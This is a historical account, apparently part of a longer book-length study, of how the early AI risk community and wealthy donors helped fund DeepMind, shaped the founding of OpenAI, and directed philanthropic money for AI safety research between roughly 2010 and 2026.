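Mallaby had unusually good access. He interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and also talked to Thiel. Much of his account therefore depends on Hassabis's memory, and Hassabis saw far more of Nosek than of Thiel. But the detail about the board meetings is the sort people tend to remember correctly, and it fits what happened in later rounds, so Mallaby is probably right about who pushed.

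If he is, the community's arguments deserve less of the credit or blame for the investment. On this account, a brilliant founder with a single obsession won Nosek over. There is also little sign that the institute had cultivated him. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, includes Thiel's foundation, which gave the institute about $1.6 million, but not Nosek. The list covers only people who gave at least $5,000 and wished to appear on it, so he may have given less or chosen not to be listed.

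Thiel was still essential. Most venture capital firms decide by a vote of the partners, and one or two partners with serious doubts can usually block a deal. Thiel thought that voting produced a portfolio of companies nobody objected to, so he let individual partners make the investments they believed in. DeepMind had no product and was based outside the United States, and a vote would quite possibly have gone against it. The community's part was to get Hassabis and Legg into one of the few firms where a single enthusiastic partner could approve an investment.

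Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although some accounts name him with Thiel as one of its original funders. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the reported sale price of $650 million, that stake would have been worth about $6.5 million. He had influence as someone the founders could talk to, but he owned too little of the company to make them do anything.

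As the sums grew, the other partners at Founders Fund asked harder questions, especially whether there would be a product. Hassabis thought this missed the point, because AGI would transform or replace every product. Nosek kept telling him that the firm would lead the next round, but in the third round it pulled out of leading at the last minute, though it still put in some money. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense from an investor who had liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else did.

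### Would somebody else have paid?

Funding for DeepMind was hard to find in 2010. Mallaby points out that AI could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat, and that most people thought a company like DeepMind was crazy. Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history, calls DeepMind close to unfundable by the usual logic of venture capital. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would gladly have built AGI at a university, and started a company only because he could not.

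It is unclear whether any of the other known backers would have funded DeepMind's start if Founders Fund had refused. Neuron Makers names Horizons Ventures, the firm of the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing, but does not say when it invested. Musk also invested. Tallinn invested after the first round, when somebody else had already taken the largest risk. Perhaps one of them would have funded the start, since all three liked unusual bets and $2 million is not a large sum for people that rich. But Hassabis would have had to find them, and it was the community that had spent years gathering rich people who took AGI seriously.

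Two or three years later, a founder as persuasive as Hassabis could surely have raised a few million dollars. Deep learning took off in 2012, and large companies began competing for AI researchers. By early 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk had all tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook had offered more than Google. Without the introduction, DeepMind would most likely have started about two years later, though it might never have existed.

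A two-year delay would have made a large difference to DeepMind, though little to the deep-learning breakthrough, in which DeepMind had no part. DeepMind used the time to hire researchers and develop programs that learned to play computer games by trial and error, and these were a good part of what Google paid for. A company founded in late 2012 would have had to compete with Google and Facebook for the same researchers from the start. Hassabis and Legg might have joined one of them instead.

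DeepMind also affected other people's decisions. Talks with Hassabis helped to alarm Musk about AI, and he later helped found OpenAI as a rival. Musk may also have set off the sale to Google by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. If DeepMind had started later, these events would have happened differently or not at all, but it is hard to say whether AI would have developed more slowly or more safely. Large companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue deep learning after 2012, and Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced. He thinks that personal quarrels, especially those involving Musk and Altman, did much to start the race, and that people have used competition with China to justify something they wanted to do anyway.

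If the race was inevitable, the 2010 introduction mostly affected which companies would lead it. If a few people's rivalries started it, helping one of them to begin early may have mattered a great deal. The evidence favours the first view for the technology, because the methods and computing power were coming from many places at once, but the second is more plausible for the rivalry between particular laboratories. In both cases the community's contribution was to the timing, since the $2 million investment was tiny beside the nearly $10 billion Google spent on DeepMind's research over the following decade.

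### What became of the safety promises

There is no sign that Founders Fund asked for any safety commitments in return for its half of DeepMind. The known commitments came four years later, as conditions of the sale to Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) says these conditions barred the use of the technology for weapons and required an independent committee to oversee it. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, was the most eager of its leaders to hold Google to an ethics and safety board.

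Safety was only one consideration in choosing a buyer. Hassabis was tired of raising money, and he believed Google's promise of enough computing power. He turned down Facebook because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk presented his bid as a way to protect DeepMind for humanity. The LessWrong reviewer notes that sources conflict on whether Musk or Google offered the company more independence, and that Musk might have struggled to raise enough money without Thiel.

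The sale also ended whatever influence the early investors had. Founders Fund and Tallinn no longer owned any of DeepMind, so it was up to the founders to enforce the conditions, and they now worked for the company they were supposed to restrain.

The safety board met at SpaceX in 2015, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, were among those who heard DeepMind's plans. Both backed OpenAI later that year, and Hassabis believed that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Suleyman kept pressing Google for outside oversight, but the LessWrong reviewer judges that he lacked the political skill to get it. The board never became a lasting check on the company.

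The ban on weapons did not last either. Google's AI principles, published in 2018, also ruled out weapons, but Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. Commercial pressure had also grown by then. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hassabis has since looked to the state for the kind of oversight he once hoped to get from a contract. In July 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the United States to set up a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. By then he was saying that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". A month later, Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects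 say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

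## How billionaires took up AI risk in 2014–2015 and OpenAI was founded

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, just after Elon Musk had tried to buy it himself. Less than two years later, Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. In between, some of the richest people in the world heard the early AI risk community's warnings, repeated them in public and paid for research, and a few decided to build the technology they had been warning about.

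### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Musk learned to fear AI partly from Hassabis, who was building it at DeepMind. In 2012 Musk told him that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if something went badly wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow them there. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, and said in 2014 that he had done so more to keep an eye on the technology than to make money.

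He also argued about it with Larry Page, then a close friend whose house he often stayed at. According to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk told a court in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk testified that when he objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species, and that OpenAI exists because of this insult.

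The dates make Musk's story doubtful. The New York Times placed the quarrel at his birthday party in July 2015, while his biographer, Walter Isaacson, placed it in 2013. If the newspaper is right, Musk had already agreed to the outline of OpenAI when Page insulted him. But the two men argued about AI more than once, and an early quarrel would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Their long disagreement probably did push him towards founding a rival, even if no single remark made him do it.

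### The readers of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligent machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He also argued that the machine's makers would have to work out how to control it before they built it, because they might not get a second chance.

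Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Two months later he recommended the book too, on stage in China with the head of the search company Baidu. In July, Fortune (2015) named Gates, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as people who feared that AI could end in disaster.

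Bostrom's book is more cautious than its famous readers were, and some people who work on AI safety complain that it draws many distinctions and makes few claims. Musk described the risk more memorably, comparing work on AI to "summoning the demon" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 2014. He also said there that he was inclined to favour national or international oversight. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety.

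The community won these readers without a conference or a forum. Bostrom's book owes a good deal to his discussions of AI with Yudkowsky over more than 15 years, but it reached Musk and Gates as a serious book from a university press.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held its first large conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference, and about 80 people came. The eleven-member scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and several computer science professors, among them Stuart Russell.

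The organisers ran the conference differently from the Singularity Summit. They kept out the press and forbade participants to repeat what others had said without permission. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists long sessions on the economy, the law and the prospects for human-level AI. Only one of the four main sessions was about an intelligence explosion, and it was held on the second evening, after participants had spent two afternoons talking on the beach. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in it, and Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel. The guests also included Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google who would soon become very important to OpenAI. The caption to the group photograph does not name Altman.

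The participants produced a list of research priorities and an open letter, which asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. According to Conn's (2015) review of the year for the institute, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but almost everyone there had signed the letter by the end. More than 8,600 people eventually signed. The mild wording made the letter easy to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the signatories accepted Bostrom's argument. However, the letter did make the subject much more respectable.

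Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute just after the conference. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and that he agreed with them. This understated his own concern, since he had been warning people about AI for months and was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. But if he meant it, support from academics helped persuade him to give, and the community would have done well to seek that support earlier.

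### How the institute divided the money

The institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in a first round and keep $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. Musk had required the institute to pay out the first $6 million in equal parts over three years, which made one- and two-year projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the institute could support all the proposals the reviewers thought strongest. Dario Amodei was one of the people who advised Open Philanthropy on the applications.

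The institute announced about $7.1 million for 37 teams. The individual grants in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to slightly less, about $6.7 million:

| Purpose | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million | $342,727 to Stuart Russell, on teaching machines human values |
| A research centre on AI strategy | 1 | $1.5 million | All to Nick Bostrom at Oxford |
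| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | $180,000 to Wendell Wallach at Yale, on responsible innovation |

About $2 million, or 30%, went to Bostrom's centre, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that grew out of the Singularity Institute. Most of the rest went to university researchers, many of whom had never received funding for such work. They studied how to make AI systems explain their decisions, how to detect when a program is about to fail, and how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons.

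Open Philanthropy was pleased with the projects chosen by the first large fund for AI safety but found faults in the process. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the grants were too small to be worth the trouble. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included so little on deep learning, the method OpenAI was about to rely on.

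### Altman's proposal

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which gives start-ups advice and a little money in return for shares. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post a week later, he asked governments to monitor work on superhuman machine intelligence, require safeguards, and fund groups that complied. He thanked Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts, so people close to the community were advising him before he had proposed a company to anyone.

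On 25 May Altman emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the researchers. He promised to support all regulation. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

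A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, which he thought was the safest kind of future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. He proposed himself and four billionaires: Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. None of the five was an AI researcher.

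Altman had been preparing a public letter on regulation, but in the same email he suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support the letter. He also offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk agreed to everything. When OpenAI launched six months later, its announcement did not call for regulation.

### Recruiting and the launch

*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Isaacson's account of a small dinner in Palo Alto at which Altman and Musk decided to go ahead with OpenAI. They discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by large companies would be safer than many independent ones, and preferred many. Altman also invited researchers to a dinner in Menlo Park. Musk, Sutskever, Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano came, as did Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe. Several of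 them already took the danger from AI seriously. Sutskever had spoken at a Future of Life Institute dinner in June, alongside Russell and Tallinn.

Sutskever was the most important recruit, because he had helped build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. Musk testified that he had done the recruiting himself and that Page never spoke to him again.

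On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team and had been cornering people at a conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman said he had. Altman cheerfully added that the team welcomed DeepMind's offers, since DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI had first offered $175,000 a year, and it added another $100,000 the day after the launch. This was still far less than some recruits could earn elsewhere, so the appeal to conscience was useful in recruiting them.

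The founders also had to decide who the announcement was for. Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers. Musk wanted it to appeal somewhat more to the general public, because he saw "a lot of value" in having people root for them, though he never suggested asking the public what it wanted done about AI. He suggested a more detailed version for recruits, and by December he was saying that the whole point of the release was to attract talent.

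OpenAI opened with $1 billion in pledges. According to Fortune (2024), Altman and Brockman had meant to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and said he would cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, in total about a seventh of the amount pledged. Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman also backed it. Thiel had now helped fund the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, though by 2015 he was also an adviser at Y Combinator and did not need the AI risk community to introduce him to Altman. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

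Even so, Musk gave roughly four times as much to the new laboratory as to the research programme on safety.

### What the founders said then and later

Most of these emails became public because Musk sued. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a competing company. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity by turning it into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after deliberating for about two hours, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but on 18 May Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk said he would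 appeal.

Because the verdict was about a deadline, the court did not decide what the founders had promised or why they had started OpenAI. The case left a large collection of emails and testimony. The emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony because nobody wrote them for a jury, although both sides chose which ones to publicise.

Both men were saying they feared AI well before they planned a company, when they had little obvious to gain from saying so. The emails are hard to explain without some real fear. But the email in which Altman proposed the laboratory is mostly about who should build AI, with little about how to make it safe.

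Distrust of Google is the motive the founders recorded most plainly at the time. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In court ten years later he spoke mainly about Page and said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. Page's reported indifference to human survival is a better reason for alarm than anything known about Hassabis, who had set up a safety board and invited Musk to it. Musk may have feared both men, but his testimony makes his motive seem simpler than it was.

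People seldom admit to ambition, but Altman's first plan put himself and Musk among the five people who would decide what was good for the world. Within two years the founders were fighting over who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Brockman testified that Musk had said people needed to know he was in charge. Altman told the court that they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", Fortune (2026) reports. He did not invent this idea for the trial, since the launch announcement contained a similar one, but his first plan would still have left control with five wealthy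 men.

*Openness.* Musk told Isaacson that he had wanted something like an AI version of Linux, the operating system that anyone may use and change. The founders were less committed to this than the name "OpenAI" implied. Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought that sharing the technology might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. He thought sharing the science was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Openness was therefore partly a tactic from the beginning, though the founders did not keep this wholly secret, since Brockman prepared an answer similar to Sutskever's for *Wired* that March.

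Musk also testified that he could have started OpenAI as a business and deliberately chose a charity. But in a November 2015 email that OpenAI published, he wrote that the proposed structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. His main complaint was about the researchers' incentives, so the email does not show that he wanted to get rich from OpenAI, but he was hardly committed to a pure charity.

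### How the warning became a reason to build

Altman's proposal follows from two beliefs that the early AI risk community had spent years spreading. The first is that nobody can reliably stop the development of AI, even by treaty. The second is that whoever builds a superintelligent machine first may control the future. Bostrom gave the second belief its best-known form, and MIRI's hope for a small team also depended on it. Someone who holds both beliefs and distrusts the leading company can easily conclude that he should overtake it.

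The community also believed a third thing, that nobody yet knew how to make such a machine safe. If this is right, it matters much less who builds it, because a well-meaning owner will lose control of it as surely as a bad one. OpenAI's founders did not reject this belief. Altman wanted safety to be a requirement, and in November 2015 he proposed requiring board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders treated safety as something that good people would deal with along the way, while MIRI had thought it so difficult that it had to come before everything else.

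The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the same objection to openness within a week of the launch, in an essay that Musk's correspondent recommended to him. He argued that if AI improves suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing the methods helps the most careless person who can afford enough computers. The founders replied that many systems of similar strength could keep a bad one in check. This may be right if progress is gradual, as Robin Hanson expected, but having many systems offers little protection if one suddenly pulls ahead, or if nobody can control any of them.

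Musk could have acted on the same fear in other ways, such as using his seat on DeepMind's safety board, paying for much more safety research or campaigning for the oversight he had called for in 2014. None of these would have put him in charge, and people who have founded several companies are perhaps unusually inclined to think they could do an important job better themselves. The community had taken its warning to founders and investors, who usually respond to a problem by starting a company.

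### Altman's tribute and Yudkowsky's answer

In February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funding. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

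Altman may not have been entirely serious in this tribute. Yudkowsky had been condemning his company for years, and, as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out, the tribute can be read as trolling. Altman also did not explain what Yudkowsky had done that was so important, and his emails to Musk in May and June 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky. However, the part about DeepMind is correct, and Altman did consult MIRI's director before publishing on AI risk. He most likely meant that Yudkowsky's ideas, some of them by way of Bostrom, had persuaded the founders that AGI was possible and would matter more than anything else. That is a large influence, though less direct than when Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

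Yudkowsky does not want the credit. In 2021 he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered as much. He later recalled crying alone at night after the launch. In a remark on the quotation site QuoteWise, he says that OpenAI came out of a conference about the risk of an AI disaster and was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the founders had worried that a secret elite might get hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

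He evidently means the Puerto Rico conference, and he gives it too much weight. Musk and Sutskever were both there, and it may have strengthened their interest. But Musk had already feared Google's AI for at least a year, and the proposal came from Altman more than four months after the conference.

Yudkowsky's larger charge is that OpenAI destroyed a fragile peace. Until 2015, most people who expected AGI and feared it could hope that DeepMind would stay well ahead and so have time to be careful. OpenAI ended that hope by becoming a second laboratory with the same ambition. Some rationalists think Yudkowsky is too harsh. They had expected AGI to come from a hedge fund or a large company with no interest in safety, and thought it was better that the leaders had at least heard the arguments. OpenAI also hired several excellent safety researchers. Others reply that those researchers could have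 worked at DeepMind, and that many of them left OpenAI anyway.

Yudkowsky is probably right that OpenAI made the race worse. Whether it ruined humanity's chances depends on how hard alignment is and what a longer period of calm would have achieved, neither of which can be determined from the founders' emails.

### OpenAI without the warnings

OpenAI's founding depended more on warnings about AI risk than DeepMind's did. Hassabis would have tried to build powerful AI even if no one had feared it. Altman was also interested in AI, but he testified that he almost did not start OpenAI, because Google seemed so far ahead that competing looked hopeless, and an ordinary investor would have agreed. Fear of what Google might do gave the founders a reason to try anyway, brought in Musk's money and contacts, and helped them recruit researchers who could earn more elsewhere.

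Without that fear, Altman might still have supported some AI research. He was setting up a research arm at Y Combinator in 2015, and he first planned to put the laboratory there. But he would have had much less money and probably no Sutskever. Such a group is unlikely to have become one of the leading AI companies.

It is less clear that OpenAI depended on the community's decision to court technologists. Musk could have read Bostrom's book even if the community had spent the previous decade talking only to professors, and the argument would have been just as alarming. The stronger connection is through DeepMind, which would probably have started later without Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel. If it had, Google could not have bought it in January 2014, and Musk would not have had a powerful rival to fear in 2015. He and Hassabis might never have had their conversation about Mars. The community's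 work with technologists therefore probably helped bring about OpenAI, mainly by helping to bring about DeepMind.

Large language models, the programs that later powered ChatGPT, would still have been developed without OpenAI. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind them, in 2017. But Google was slower to offer such programs to the public and hurried only after ChatGPT proved popular, so without OpenAI the commercial race might have begun a year or two later. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, would not have started when and as it did. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI might have been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up progress. Alexander Berger, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, repeated this view in a 2021 interview without endorsing it, but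 said he had not seen the movement grapple with it much.

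## What the donors paid for and how their choices shaped the field

The early AI risk community cost very little by Silicon Valley standards. Peter Thiel's foundation gave the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, a total of $1,627,000, and Jaan Tallinn gave it about $1,631,000. From 2015, a few donors began giving far larger sums to a wider range of groups. Public money was still scarce, so these donors and their advisers largely decided which work became part of AI safety.

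| Donor | Recipient | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | From 2006 | $1.6 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | Several years | $1.6 million |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | From 2015 | $38 million |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2016–2020 | $14.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | 2016 and 2021 | $17.5 million |
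| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | MIRI | 2021 | $15.6 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | 2021 | Reportedly $500 million |
| FTX Future Fund | Many causes, including AI safety | 2022 | About $160 million promised |
| Coefficient Giving | AI work of all kinds | Since January 2024 | Over $205 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | MIRI | 2026 | $10 million |

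### Thiel, Tallinn and the programmers

Thiel began by matching other people's gifts, and by 2007 he was offering up to $200,000. The institute was one of several unusual causes he supported. In September 2006 he promised $3.5 million for anti-ageing research, more than twice what his foundation ever gave the institute. By 2011 he had reportedly given $1.25 million to a group that wanted to found self-governing communities at sea. He seems to have liked bold futurist projects in general, so his gifts are weak evidence that he accepted the argument about extinction.

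Tallinn's support went beyond his own gifts. He is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave another $3.4 million, according to MIRI. Among the donors below these two, MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Loren Merritt, who develops video compression software, and Edwin Evans, the co-founder of Linc Global, as having given at least $500,000 each. Merritt gave $750,000, nearly half as much as Thiel.

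In 2015 MIRI's income was about $1.6 million, as much as Thiel gave it altogether. It could have survived losing him, but losing technologists as a group would have been much harder to survive.

### Cryptocurrency fortunes

Cryptocurrencies made some of the community's sympathisers very rich. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two such gifts. An anonymous investor had given tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had surprised MIRI the day before with another $4.4 million. The two gifts totalled more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. The investor capped MIRI's spending from the larger gift at $2.5 million a year until 2025.

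Buterin gave far more to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, during a brief craze for joke currencies such as Shiba Inu, he received a huge quantity of the tokens, worth more than $1 billion at their peak. According to PANews' *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), he gave the institute half of the Shiba Inu tokens. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* puts that gift at $500 million, which would make it one of the largest the field has ever received.

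Such money rises and falls with the market. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping to raise $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that falling cryptocurrency prices may have kept some usual donors away. Then an anonymous donor, probably another Ethereum investor, gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. MIRI now campaigns among politicians and the public, but the 350 people gave only about 11% of the total.

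### Open Philanthropy's choice between MIRI and the universities

Open Philanthropy became the field's largest regular funder soon after 2015, and Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind, thinks it chose badly. Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and criticised the organisation publicly in 2012. Ngo argued in 2026 that Karnofsky had dismissed MIRI for years because it lacked prestige. In Ngo's account, once *Superintelligence* had made the subject respectable, Karnofsky gave most of the money to prestigious institutions and little to the people who had been right first. Ngo has an interest here, as he now works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of reasoning and goal-seeking that was MIRI's speciality. He has also given MIRI about $10,000.

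His figures match the funder's records, but he compares totals for grants of different lengths:

| Grant from Open Philanthropy | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1.1 million |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1.25 million |
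| OpenAI, 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10 million |

Russell's grant was eleven times the size of MIRI's first one, but only about twice as much per year. From October 2017, MIRI received slightly more per year than Russell did. Ngo counts nearly $10 million for university groups in 2017, including the Montreal grant, and says that MIRI received less than a tenth of that year's AI safety money. This is correct only because the total includes the OpenAI grant, without which MIRI's share would have been more than a quarter.

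Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's research with unusual care. It asked for five of MIRI's best recent results and sent them to four technical advisers and eight outside academics, though one result was too new for outside review. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The advisers judged the five results together to be about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work.

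Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant so far. Ngo describes this as largely a "participation grant", a payment for MIRI's time. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase, but said that paying for MIRI's time would not by itself justify the full amount. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on alignment and to keep an unusual approach going in case its own assessment was wrong.

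Ngo's charge that the funder relied on the taste of people who didn't take AGI seriously is only partly fair. It may be true of the outside academics, but it isn't true of the four advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. They had just helped write their own research agenda, which tied safety to ordinary machine learning. They disagreed with MIRI about what would work, and their advice about deep learning has held up, since it did produce the most capable systems. But the funder was relying on MIRI's rivals to judge its research. Rivalry didn't determine every adviser's view, though, since Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

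A very positive review from a respected machine-learning researcher helped to change the result a year later. The review, described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, but it raised its support to $3.75 million and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) notes that the funder usually preferred to give no more than half, so that the organisations it supported would keep their independence.

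The 2016 refusal cost MIRI only about $1.25 million over two years, because the larger grant came so soon, and it is hard to believe that this changed the history of AI. Wei Dai has objected to Ngo that more money might have paid for MIRI's plan to build a superintelligence with a small team, though others doubt MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. In any case, MIRI received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and at the end of that year it said its newer line of research had largely failed. Ngo's case about OpenAI is stronger.

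### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. When it explained the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable.

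Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that researchers would see safety as a more respectable career if a leading laboratory took it seriously. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement between them.

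The funder also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, were now researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties mattered because Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations most worth getting close to, relying largely, it said, on its advisers' views. Some of the people it consulted about OpenAI therefore worked there. They were right about OpenAI's importance, but they were badly placed to ask whether it should exist. Daniela and Dario Amodei later founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, joined it in 2025.

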